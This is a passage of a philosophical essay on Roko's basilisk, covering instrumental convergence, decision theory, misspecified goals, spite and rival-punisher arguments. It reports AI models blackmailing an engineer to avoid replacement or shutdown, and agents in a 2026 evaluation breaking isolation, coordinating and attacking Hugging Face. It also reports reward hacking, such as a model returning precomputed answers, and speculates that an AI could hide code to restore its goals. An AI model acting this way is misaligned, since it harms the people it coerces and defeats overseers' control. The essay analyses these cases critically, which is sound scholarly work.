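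An example from Weatherson shows why it is hard to justify treating a near match as good enough. Dr. Evil puts an epistemology student and her 999 duplicates in 1,000 rooms whose colours run through the whole colour circle. Nobody can distinguish neighbouring rooms, so Elga's principle seems to require each student to think she is as likely to be next door as in her own room. Applied from room to room, the principle would require a student in a green room to give the same credence to being in a red one, although she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson suggests that Elga could avoid this by using a stricter test of similarity, which would exclude even more of the AI's attempts to duplicate Alice.

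Alice could still worry that a copy with the wrong memories would feel as real as she does. Elga treats this as an ordinary sceptical hypothesis, like the idea that she is a brain in a vat and most of her beliefs are false. He thinks people may reasonably give such hypotheses very little credence even if they cannot rule them out.

A stronger principle would make poor copies more troubling. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider the view that, before considering any evidence, one should assign equal probability to being any two people in the same world, whether or not their experiences match. In their example, ten equally likely worlds each contain ten people with ten different experiences. In each world, a different one of the ten is right about their surroundings and the other nine are deluded. Under the stronger principle,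 each person should be 90% confident that they are deluded, even though no two people in a world have the same experience.

Dogramaci and colleagues explore giving deceived people less weight instead. If each counted for a tenth as much, Dr. Evil would think he had a 1 in 11 chance of being Dup. The Force could make up for this by creating ten times as many duplicates. The discount also has a strange consequence for fair coins. Suppose someone who is not deceived lives on Monday and dies, and a fair coin then decides whether the only person alive on Tuesday is deceived (heads) or not (tails). With the same discount, heads gets a probability of about 35% before any evidence comes in.

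Alice also has to consider that her memories may be invented. Elga assumes that Dr. Evil knows duplication is possible but does not think anyone can fabricate memories from scratch. Dr. Evil can therefore trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life, while doubting that he is the one who lived it. Alice cannot trust her memories in this way if she thinks she may be a reconstruction, because an AI might have made up anything she remembers, including what she has read about future AIs and what they want from her. She would then have little reason to think that paying would save her.

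## Self-preservation and the wish to have been created

Roko's AI wanted to exist early so that it could save lives. In many later versions, the AI isn't benevolent and simply wants to exist, on the grounds that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. The arguments for that claim are good, but they concern an agent that already exists and is deciding what to do next.

### The chess robot

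In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will play no more games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and take resources from people.

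The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, would help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. An agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake still has a reason to pursue it if its goal extends into the future and it can do more for that goal by continuing to exist. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Few people feel an urge to file a tax return, for example, even though most have a good reason to file one.

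He also thought that keeping the same goals mattered more to an agent than survival. A program can move to another machine or copy itself exactly, so it may lose little if one copy stops running and the others continue its work. A robot that wanted as many games of chess as possible, whoever played them, might welcome being replaced by a faster machine with the same goal.

### Agents with random desires

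J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. Gallow assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy her. We have no reason to expect a higher number for one world than for another, numbers above the average are as likely as numbers equally far below it, and knowing one world's number doesn't help us predict the others. It follows that if Sia makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. If the options are to resist being switched off or to allow it, the chance that she resists is 50%.

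Gallow finds that Sia tends to prefer options that lead to more choices later. He shows that this differs from a preference for survival, because it can lead her to risk death even though a dead agent makes no choices. Suppose that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. She has eleven possible plans, and only one of them takes the safe option immediately. If she is equally likely to adopt any of the plans and then sticks to it, the chance that she starts by playing roulette is 10 in 11.

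Gallow agrees with Bostrom that agents will tend to keep their goals, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of two outcomes she now prefers, whereas if she changes them, she gets a third outcome with no alternative. If her liking for each of the three comes from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with Gallow's result, because agents may tend to do things that rationality does not require.

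I think Gallow shows that intelligence alone does not make an agent want to live, but we can learn less from his result about the AI systems that people are likely to build. His result concerns random desires, which are very strange. Sia might prefer, for no further reason, that someone switch her off at noon rather than a minute later. Developers train their systems to complete tasks, and Gallow agrees it is fair to worry that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it. If the task takes a long time and nobody else will finish it, Omohundro's argument still applies.

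The strength of an AI's reason to survive also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne regard the exact force of these arguments as unsettled. They point out that a state can seek power without destroying every rival, because it may care about other things too. An AI could likewise prefer to survive without being willing to do everything that would help it do so.

### Three different aims

If Omohundro is right, though, nearly every advanced AI will try to preserve itself. A commenter on the forum post *Acausal normalcy* suggested that, because an AI has to exist before it can preserve itself, the best course may be to help create such AIs. The commenter was highly unsure about this, and also unsure which AIs to help.

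The premise is true. But someone who looks both ways before crossing the road is trying to stay alive, and she need not have any opinion about whether her parents should have met. Three aims are easy to confuse here:

| The AI's aim | Whether the argument for self-preservation supports it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| To go on existing | Yes, for most long-term goals | Nothing |
| To have been created | No | Some way for the AI to make its own creation likelier |
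| To exist in more possible worlds, or sooner | No | Updatelessness, and a goal that a substitute would not serve as well |

The AI can do nothing to further the second aim, which is to have been created. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that any argument like Bostrom's needs an account of what it is for an act to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support his alarming conclusions. On one account, an act promotes a goal by making it more probable. The chess robot therefore promotes its goal when it guards its power cable, because it will probably play more games. Punishing Alice for refusing to help does not promote the AI's goal of having been created, because once the AI is able to punish her, the probability that it was created is already 1.

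The basilisk threat requires the third aim. An updateless AI can treat its own existence as something still to be gained, as in the existence case. But this depends on how the AI makes decisions, and an agent can strongly want to survive without reasoning this way. A CDT agent, for example, will protect its power supply but never try to influence whether somebody built it.

### Whether another agent would do

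Achieving the AI's goal also has to depend on this particular AI. In the existence case, existing was worth 1,000 units to the AI, and not existing was worth nothing. Those values make sense if nobody else would pursue its goal. But if the AI wants paperclips, and another company would have built an equally good paperclip maker, the first AI would have lost very little by not existing.

Let *s* be the chance that, if this AI never exists, another one comes along and achieves just as much for the same goal. Existing is then worth only 1,000 × (1 − *s*) more to the AI than not existing. Keep the other figures as they were, and suppose again that Alice would never help an AI that was going to spare her. The probability that she helps an AI that would punish her, *h*₁, must then satisfy

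$$0.02 \times 1000(1-s)\,h_1 > 0.5(1-h_1)$$

| Chance of an equally good substitute (*s*) | What *h*₁ must exceed for punishing to pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 99% | about 71% |
| 100% | impossible |

If several groups were trying to build an AI that would help humanity, any of them might have succeeded, and a benevolent AI would have little reason to care which one did.

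An AI might still care about when it was created. If it wanted to save lives, a year's delay would mean more than 50 million lives lost, at the rate Roko had in mind. For many other goals, a delay matters much less. An AI that expected to make paperclips at a steady rate for ten billion years would lose one ten-billionth of its output by starting a year late. An AI that wanted to prove a particular theorem, and did not mind when, would lose nothing.

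A selfish goal would rule out substitutes. If the robot wants to play chess itself, no other robot will do. But UDT, as Dai noted, does not accommodate selfish goals, and somebody else can often achieve the impersonal goals that do fit the theory.

Some goals avoid both difficulties. An AI might want a program with exactly its own code to exist in the greatest number of possible worlds. Or it might have an impersonal goal so peculiar that no other AI would ever share it, perhaps because of an accident in its training. Neither goal is absurd, but an AI could prefer not to be switched off without having either one.

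### Whether a common motive makes punishers likelier

Defenders of the basilisk may say that self-preservation at least makes a punisher more likely than if punishing required some arbitrary quirk, because almost every AI would want to preserve itself.

The more common a motive is, the less it helps to identify the few agents that would punish people after the fact. Suppose that 95% of possible future AIs want to survive. Even if every punisher is among them, learning that an AI wants to survive raises the probability that it is a punisher by at most about 5% of its previous value (a factor of 1/0.95).

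The frequency of this kind of punisher depends on how many of the AIs that want to survive also have the other features. If 1 in 1,000 of them does, about 1 in 1,050 of all possible AIs is a punisher of this kind. An arbitrary taste for harming people who had not helped might be rarer or more common than that. We cannot tell which from Omohundro's argument, because it does not estimate how often an AI will be updateless, have a goal that no substitute could serve, or find that its victims could predict its policy.

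A more ingenious defence is that if people help the AIs that would punish them, those AIs will exist in more possible worlds than the merciful ones, whatever reasons people had for building them. This is a kind of natural selection and does not require the AI to reason correctly about anything, but the effect is weak. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 potential AIs would punish Alice, and that she can identify them perfectly and always helps them. With the figures from the existence case, each punisher has a 12% chance of existing and each of the others has a 10% chance. The proportion of punishers among the AIs that exist rises only to about 1 in 830. If Alice cannot tell them apart, it stays at 1 in 1,000.

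Self-preservation could also lead an AI to punish people without any unusual decision theory. Like Miller and colleagues, Omohundro considers an agent that changes its own goals to make its threats credible. In an example he credits to Carl Shulman, the agent gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who has harmed it, even at a loss to itself, and lets its opponents see this. An AI that expected people to try to switch it off might do this to survive.

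Would such an AI take revenge on those who had refused to help create it? It would only need to threaten the people who could still harm it. Extending the desire to everyone who had ever been unhelpful would commit it to more punishment without deterring anybody else. It might do so by mistake, if it described its new desire too broadly, but then it would punish people because it had come to value punishing them. (See "Misspecified goals that would favour punishment".)

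Wanting to survive could just as well make an AI lenient. While people can still switch it off, torturing some of them would give the rest a strong reason to do so. Once they can no longer threaten it, it doesn't need to frighten them to survive.

The argument does have one use for the basilisk's defenders. If an AI has any preference about its own creation, it is more likely to be glad of it than to regret it. This gives us some reason to think that punishers of those who refused are more common than punishers of those who helped. (See "Whether the threats of different possible agents cancel".)

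### AI systems that blackmailed people

Researchers can now test whether AI systems will threaten people to survive. In 2025, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of the test in *Agentic Misalignment*.

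Anthropic followed this with a study of 16 models, including those of its competitors. Each model's instructions gave it a goal, and the emails showed that the company was about to abandon that goal and that an executive planned to shut the model down. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic study leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, leading models resorted to blackmail between 65% and 96% of the time. Anthropic reported a rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

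The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. Some models blackmailed the executive when they faced replacement but the company still shared their goal, and some did so when the company had changed its goal but did not plan to replace them. With neither pressure, the models almost never blackmailed the executive.

In one variation of the earlier test, the emails stated that the replacement would share Claude's values and be more capable, yet Claude still resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. On Bostrom's account, an agent should welcome such a replacement, since it would do more for the same goals. Claude may have put some value on its own continuation, or it may have been imitating threatened characters in the stories it was trained on. Either way, a trained system can act as if no substitute is acceptable, which makes one of the basilisk's extra requirements less far-fetched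 than it first appears.

The experiments have obvious weaknesses. The researchers showed the model the affair and the shutdown together, with few other emails to distract it and little time to try anything else. The setup also resembles a thriller plot in which the affair is there to be used for blackmail, and language models are trained on a great many thrillers. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail somebody in ordinary use.

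Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it thought it was being tested. So the high rates do not seem to come from the model playing along with a suspected test. But the researchers sorted responses by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed. A model that is about to behave well may be more likely to say that it is in a test.

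A more recent incident occurred without a staged scenario, during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. Some of the tasks had accidentally become impossible to solve legitimately. In August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had set up a message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the evaluation scored them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they had also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group.

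This is close to what Omohundro predicted about resources, but it does not fit the picture of an AI desperate to preserve itself, because some of the agents sacrificed the environments they were running in to pass information to the others. Bostrom's view that shared goals can matter more than the survival of any one copy describes this behaviour better than the chess robot does.

### Threats with present leverage

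Anthropic's models used ordinary blackmail. The executive had not yet shut the model down and could still change his mind. The model knew his secret and could write to him, so he did not have to predict what some unknown agent would do in the distant future. If he gave in, the model would go on running. A CDT agent that wanted to survive could have sent the same email, because all the benefits would come after sending it.

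The researchers counted threats, which are easy to make, but Roko's argument depends on what happens after a threat has failed. Suppose the executive ignores the email and the shutdown is now certain. Revealing the affair will no longer save the model, so it must decide whether to carry out the threat anyway, as Bob had to once Alice had kept her money. A model that blackmailed people in every trial might still say nothing at this point, so we can't infer from a high rate of blackmail whether a model would carry out its threats.

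The results make it harder to assume that future AIs will be too decent to coerce anyone. People who doubted the basilisk mainly because they assumed this have reason to be a little more worried. The experiments were not designed to test updatelessness or what the target can know, so they don't resolve doubts about either.

A more relevant experiment would give an AI a list of people who had opposed its development, and a way to harm them that would leave it slightly worse off. Nobody could shut it down, and nobody else would ever learn what it had done. If it harmed them anyway, that would at least show it was willing to punish people for the past. The researchers would then have to find out why, because a model that had read about Roko's basilisk might be acting out the story.

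## Misspecified goals that would favour punishment

If an AI harmed people who had opposed its development, even though nobody could shut it down or find out what it had done, the simplest explanation would be that harming them was part of its goal. Its developers would hardly have intended this, so the goal would be misspecified, meaning that it differed from the one they had in mind. Almost any mistake in an AI's goal could be dangerous, but very few mistakes would make it punish people for not helping to create it.

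### How a goal can go wrong

Developers often train an AI by rewarding it for good results, but the reward may be a poor measure of what they want. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

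Newer systems exploit their rewards in cleverer ways. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster program. Instead, the model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also seem to have focused mainly on how the evaluation scored them.

Even if the reward is right, an AI may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent they had trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end.

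In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

A programmer can also put a minus sign where there should be a plus. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, when a change to their code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The text stayed fluent because the bug also reversed a second term in the formula. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered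 the problem only after it had finished.

### Four goals compared

Four possible goals show what such mistakes would have to produce for Roko's threat to work.

| What the AI wants | Would it punish people for not helping? | Does the harm depend on what the target did? | Decision theory required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The greatest total welfare, with early creation counted as a large gain | Only if the threat saved enough lives to outweigh the harm | Yes | Updateless |
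| As many paperclips as possible | Only if the threat led to more paperclips | Yes, though helpers may die anyway | Updateless |
| The punishment of people who did not help | Yes | Yes | Any, including CDT |
| The suffering of others | It would harm them whether they helped or not | No | Any, including CDT |

Of these AIs, only one that wants non-helpers punished would both carry out the punishment under causal decision theory (CDT) and spare people who had helped. But its developers would have to give it that peculiar goal by accident.

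### Total welfare and humanity's considered values

Roko attributed his threat to an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky proposed this goal in 2004 because he thought programmers could not write down everything people value and should not impose their own values on everyone else. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these wishes largely agreed, which is why he called the goal coherent. LessWrong's page describes the goal as a way to pursue human goals that leaves room for moral progress.

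Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no AI with this goal would do what Roko feared, because torture and blackmail go against common human values. The AI would also have to consult the wishes of the donors it was going to torture.

Human values may not be so gentle. Many religions have taught that sinners suffer forever, and people everywhere want to punish wrongdoers. Some of these beliefs might not survive better information, but nobody has carried out the extrapolation, so Yudkowsky is guessing at its result. His guess is fairly safe in this case, because even someone who believes in harsh punishment would find Roko's scenario perverse. It punishes people who gave money to protect humanity, but less than they could have, and spares those who ignored the problem.

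The threat makes more sense if the developers replace humanity's considered values with a cruder objective, such as the greatest total welfare by any means. At 150,000 deaths a day, an AI that arrived one minute earlier could save about 104 people. Suppose that a donor's help would bring it forward by that minute, and that the AI regards the punishment as equivalent to the loss of *L* lives. If nobody would help an AI that was going to spare them, then, ignoring the resources used, a policy of punishing refusals raises total welfare when

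$$104\,h_1 > L(1-h_1)$$

where *h*₁ is again the probability that the donor helps an AI that would really punish a refusal. If the punishment is as bad as ten deaths, *h*₁ has to be above about 9%. If it is as bad as 1,000 deaths, *h*₁ has to be above about 91%.

Only an updateless AI could make this calculation. An AI that took the past as given and wanted to maximize total welfare would strongly oppose punishing donors, because the punishment would only add suffering.

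Even an updateless AI might do better by rewarding people who had helped, because keeping a promise of reward adds to total welfare, while carrying out a threat reduces it. Fear of torture might influence some people more than any reward would, especially if they expected the AI to give everyone a pleasant life anyway. But the AI would have to establish this before it chose the crueller policy.

### A goal indifferent to people

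An AI that wanted only paperclips would not mind torturing anyone, so its threshold for *h*₁ in the existence case would be 2.4%. A benevolent AI's concern for Alice raises that threshold to about 34%.

Indifference removes an objection to punishment but supplies no motive. Every machine that tortured Alice could be making paperclips instead, so the AI would still have to be updateless, and its own creation would have to have mattered for the number of paperclips. (See "Self-preservation and the wish to have been created".)

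Such an AI would also have trouble offering Alice safety. Miller and colleagues note that a paperclip maximiser would turn every atom in the universe into paperclips if it could, including Alice's. Under CDT, the AI has no more reason to spare her for having helped than to torture her for having refused. Helping would gain her nothing unless the AI's policy also included sparing helpers, which would leave it less raw material for paperclips.

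It is also hard to know in advance what would count as helping. Hardly anyone would try to build a machine that turned the world into paperclips, so its creators would probably have been trying to build something else. Anyone who funded their work would have helped create that machine without knowing it. A person who wanted to please such an AI before it existed would have to guess which well-meaning project would go wrong, and how.

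### Anger as a commitment

People often carry out threats at a loss because they are angry. *Emotions*, a page on behavioural economics, gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain if a company provides bad service. After bad service, staying quiet is worth 1 to the customer and complaining is worth −1, so the threat is not credible. But if complaining also gives the customer 3 units of satisfaction, complaining is worth 2, so the threat becomes credible and the company provides good service.

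The same change would solve Bob's problem in the inheritance case. Let *v* be the satisfaction he would get from punishing Alice for keeping her money. Punishing her gives him *v* − 5 and sparing her gives him 0, so he punishes her if *v* is above 5. If Alice knows he would punish her, she leaves him the money. Bob can follow CDT throughout, because he is not trying to influence the past.

The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked which tastes would help people who need to commit to actions that will later seem unattractive. Someone who blushes when she lies will sometimes wish she didn't, but others have more reason to trust her. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's later book, applies this to anger. A calm person who has been cheated may decide that revenge is not worth the trouble,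 but an angry person takes revenge regardless, and people who expect this are less likely to cheat him.

In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) compares anger to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a network of nuclear bombs that goes off automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. Anger can only deter people if the angry person cannot control it, and it can be wildly disproportionate. Pinker repeats Frank's remark that Britain could have given every Falkland Islander a Scottish castle and a lifetime pension for what it spent retaking the islands from Argentina in 1982.

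Anger also has to be visible to deter anyone. In the film, the Soviets have not yet told anyone about their machine, so it fails to prevent an attack. Pinker suggests this is why strong emotions show on our faces, through muscles we cannot fully control. Collins is less sure that emotions are hard to fake, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy.

A vengeful AI in 2060 would be like the secret Doomsday Machine. Nobody in 2010 could have seen its face or read its code, so its vengefulness could not have deterred anyone from refusing, but it might still torture those who refused. If an AI that wants revenge exists, it is likely to carry out the punishment. For the threat to be credible, Alice must also have good reason to expect such an AI, and she doesn't get one from the fact that human anger can be useful.

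*Emotions as strategic signals* questions the game theory behind Frank's account. It argues that he must be relying on something like Gauthier's defence of sticking to plans that go against one's interests, which has met with devastating criticism. That criticism matters less for an AI whose main goal was to see non-helpers punished, because punishing them would be in its interests.

### Why human anger is a poor model

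Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, describe how anger depends on what people expected. In one of their games, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or she can grab. If she grabs, he can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish her, which leaves them both with nothing. The second player's utility is

$$u_2 = \pi_2 - \theta F \pi_1$$

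where *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two players' payoffs in dollars and *θ* measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her. His frustration *F* is the amount by which the best payoff he can still get falls short of what he had expected.

If he expected her to share, then *F* is 13 − 3, or 10. Accepting is worth 3 − 170*θ* to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes her if *θ* is above about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, *F* is zero and he takes the $3, however bad-tempered he is.

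Making a threat can therefore help make it credible. If he threatens to punish her and they both come to expect her to back down, he will be frustrated if she doesn't. Dufwenberg and colleagues also tested this in an experiment. Players who could send messages used them to make threats. These threats changed players' expectations, deterred some players from grabbing and led to more punishment at the punisher's own expense.

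Alice has already refused by the time Bob exists, so he never has an expectation for her to disappoint, and in this model nobody can be frustrated at the start of the game. He might assume that she had been generous and later find out that she had not, but he could not have warned her. An AI with something like human anger would be more likely to direct it at people who let it down during its lifetime. To punish Alice reliably, Bob would need a colder and more specific wish for people like her to suffer, whatever he had expected of them.

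### How training might produce spite

An AI could come to want to harm people without anyone intending it. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. They distinguish vengefulness, directed at those who seem to have done wrong, from generalised spite, directed at everyone, and suggest several ways training might produce them.

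Vengefulness might help an AI in training if it made other agents give in, as Frank argued about humans. But this works only if the others can tell that the AI is vengeful. Macé and colleagues note that, in models of how preferences evolve, selection does not favour spite that nobody can observe. The people of 2010 will not take part in the AI's training, and their actions could not have depended on its goals. Training therefore cannot favour a grudge against them for its effect on what they did. At most, the AI could learn to resent the agents it trained with and later extend that resentment to people in the past.

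Developers may also select whichever of several competing agents scores highest. Each agent then gains by harming its rivals, and may come to value harming others for its own sake. This would be closer to generalised spite than to a grudge, because an agent would gain just as much from lowering the score of a rival that was once helpful.

An AI that learns by imitating people could pick up their vengefulness. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people who take revenge often pay little attention to deterrence. In experiments, for example, they punish partners they know they will never meet again. Imitation is also the most direct route to the basilisk's goal, because human writing includes the idea of an AI that punishes people for not helping it, along with many arguments that it would not. An AI that imitated the story would be copying a fictional character, and it could do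 so even if no decision theory justified the punishment.

Training may also fail to moderate a punishment that is never carried out. Suppose that several agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a defector forever. If nobody defects, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. An AI could leave training ready to inflict terrible punishments that its developers had never seen. This could explain why an AI's revenge might be extreme, but not why it would regard a failure to donate as defection.

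To become Roko's punisher, an AI would have to be vengeful, treat a failure to help as a wrong, and apply this to people who acted before it existed. Each step is possible, and the last two do not follow from the first. An AI with a grievance might even blame the people who had built it. (See "Whether the threats of different possible agents cancel".)

Developers can make spite less likely by scoring agents on their own performance instead of comparing them with rivals, and by removing needless retaliation from their training examples. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this would work if an AI's training had gone wrong in other ways. They also recognise that an AI may sometimes need to punish others to deter bad behaviour, and suggest that in principle developers might want its policy on this to be updateless. Developers who chose such a policy could be deliberately giving the AI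 part of Roko's reasoning.

### An AI that makes itself vengeful

An AI might also rewrite its goals to make itself vengeful, although this would come too late to influence people who have already chosen. Miller and colleagues add that an AI would prefer to convince others that it had changed its goals without actually changing them. It might hide a program in its own code that later restored its old goals. Other agents would know this, so they would look for evidence that was hard to fake.

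How much an AI changes its own goals may depend on its rivals. Miller and colleagues think that an AI which quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its original goals. The AI in Roko's story, which runs the world, is in roughly this position. At the other extreme, many equally matched AIs might compete so fiercely that each replaced nearly all of its original goals with ones that influenced its rivals. Vengefulness could then become common, but an AI that spent resources on punishing harmless people from the past would fall behind those that punished only competitors.

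### Malice

The accidents that developers have documented look more like general malice than revenge. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, and it gave hostile answers about humans in general rather than singling out people who had failed to help it. Similarly, if developers meant to maximise welfare but got the sign wrong, the AI would try to make everyone miserable, including the people who had funded it.

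An AI that would harm Alice whatever she does gives her no reason to help it. Suppose it will do her 100 units of harm if it comes to exist. As in the existence case, it has a 10% chance of existing if she refuses and a 12% chance if she helps, and helping costs her 20. Her expected utility is −10 if she refuses and −32 (−20 − 12) if she helps. If she expected more harm from the AI, she would have more reason to keep it from being built.

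A malicious AI might still want help, since the sooner it existed, the more suffering it could cause. It could try to get help by sparing people who had helped. Because it would want to hurt Alice anyway, it would need to make a credible promise to spare her rather than a credible threat to hurt her. Under CDT, it would torture her even if she had helped. An updateless AI might keep the promise, but only if her help had depended on whether it really would, and she would be no better able to predict whether an AI would keep such a promise than whether it would carry out a threat.

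## Whether the threats of different possible agents cancel

If one possible AI might punish Alice for refusing to help and another might punish her for helping, the two dangers could cancel, leaving her free to ignore both. Critics of Pascal's wager have made a similar argument about gods since the eighteenth century.

### The many-gods objection

The mathematician Blaise Pascal set out his wager in notes that became part of his *Pensées*. He was not trying to prove that God exists, only that believing in God is the best bet. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* treats as standard, someone who wagers for God gains an infinite good if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value. If *p* is the probability that God exists and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the finite values, then

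$$E(\text{wager for God}) = p\cdot\infty + (1-p)f_1 = \infty$$

$$E(\text{wager against God}) = p f_2 + (1-p)f_3$$

The second sum is finite, so Pascal concludes that you should wager for God whenever *p* is above zero, however small.

Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's Wager that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". The argument works equally well for any god who rewards believers, and such gods are easy to invent. James Cargile proposed one for every real number *x*, a god who likes contemplating *x* more than anything else. These gods compete for worshippers, but an unbeliever does badly with most of them, so critics added a god who saves only sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* also mention Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

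Duncan argues in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that a large chance of an infinite reward is better than a tiny one. Suppose an urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if you draw a black ball, and another wins if you draw the white one. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet anyone would choose the first. The example counts against critics who think any chance that a god rewards sceptics is enough to defeat Pascal's wager, since they assume that all chances of an infinite reward are worth the same.

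Duncan's solution is to treat heaven as an enormous finite good, *H*. Let *p*<sub>c</sub> be the probability of a god who saves only Christians, *p*<sub>s</sub> the probability of a god who saves only sceptics, and *f* the worldly price of belief, adjusted for the chance of paying it. Christian belief is then the better bet when

$$p_c - p_s > \frac{f}{H}$$

The larger *H* is, the smaller the difference in probability has to be to matter. A rival god therefore cancels Pascal's god only if the two are almost equally probable.

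### The sum for rival punishers

The same sum applies to AIs. Let *a* be the probability that an AI comes to exist and punishes Alice if she refuses to help, and *b* the probability that one comes to exist and punishes her if she helps. Either punishment would cost her 100 units and helping costs her 20, so

$$V(\text{help}) = -20 - 100b$$

$$V(\text{refuse}) = -100a$$

Helping is better only if *a* − *b* is above 0.2. Alice should keep her money even if she thinks there is a 30% chance of punishment for refusing and a 15% chance of punishment for helping. But the required difference shrinks as the punishment gets worse:

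| Harm of either punishment | How far *a* must exceed *b* for helping to pay |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000002 |

Suppose *a* is 0.1% and the harm is a million units. Alice can safely refuse only if *b* is at least 0.098%, which is 2% lower than *a*. Showing that an AI with the opposite demand is possible doesn't establish that *b* is that high.

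The two AIs might also punish her with different severity, and then helping is the better choice when *aH*<sub>a</sub> − *bH*<sub>b</sub> is greater than 20. An AI that hated its own existence might be a tenth as likely as one that was glad to exist, but if it tortured people ten times as badly, it would matter just as much to Alice's decision.

Another possible agent would punish people for giving in to threats. Its motive could be to make threats less profitable, much as some governments forbid families to pay ransoms. If *g* is the probability of such an agent, a frightened Alice should help only when

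$$a - b - g > \frac{20}{H}$$

Someone who funds AI research out of enthusiasm can leave *g* out, because she isn't giving in to anyone. But the basilisk argument is aimed at people who would help out of fear. An agent that punished those people would face the usual difficulty that its victims must be able to predict its real policy. This lowers all three probabilities without making them equal.

### Whether the probabilities are lopsided

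Defenders of the basilisk say the probabilities cannot be equal, because an agent is more likely to be glad that it was created than to regret it. Suppose that, of the AIs that would punish Alice over their creation, 90% would punish her for refusing to help and 10% for helping. If the total probability of such an AI is *t*, then *a* − *b* is 0.8*t*. With a harm of a million units, helping has the higher expected value whenever *t* is above 1 in 40,000.

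Defenders of Pascal's wager also argue that some gods are more probable than others. Jeff Jordan suggests dismissing outlandish gods that have "no backing of tradition", and William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect god is the simplest hypothesis.

People have been retelling the story of Roko's basilisk since 2010, and hardly anyone tells the opposite one. Some defenders call the familiar version a focal point, an option that people who cannot communicate are likely to settle on because it stands out. An AI that wanted to influence people before it existed would need a demand they could guess, and the basilisk's demand is the one they have heard of.

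But a demand's fame is poor evidence that any AI will enforce it. An AI that was going to spare everyone would benefit just as much from people knowing the story. An agent that punished people for giving in would also need them to have heard the story, so the story's fame may raise *g* along with *a*.

The argument from gladness is better, but it leaves out competition. An agent is glad of its own creation, and helping one AI may make another less likely to be built. Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, each have a 10% chance of building their AI. If Alice gives money to Ash, Ash's chance rises to 12% and Birch's falls to 8%. Both AIs are updateless, and, as in the existence case, each values existing at 1,000 units and would lose 5 units by punishing her.

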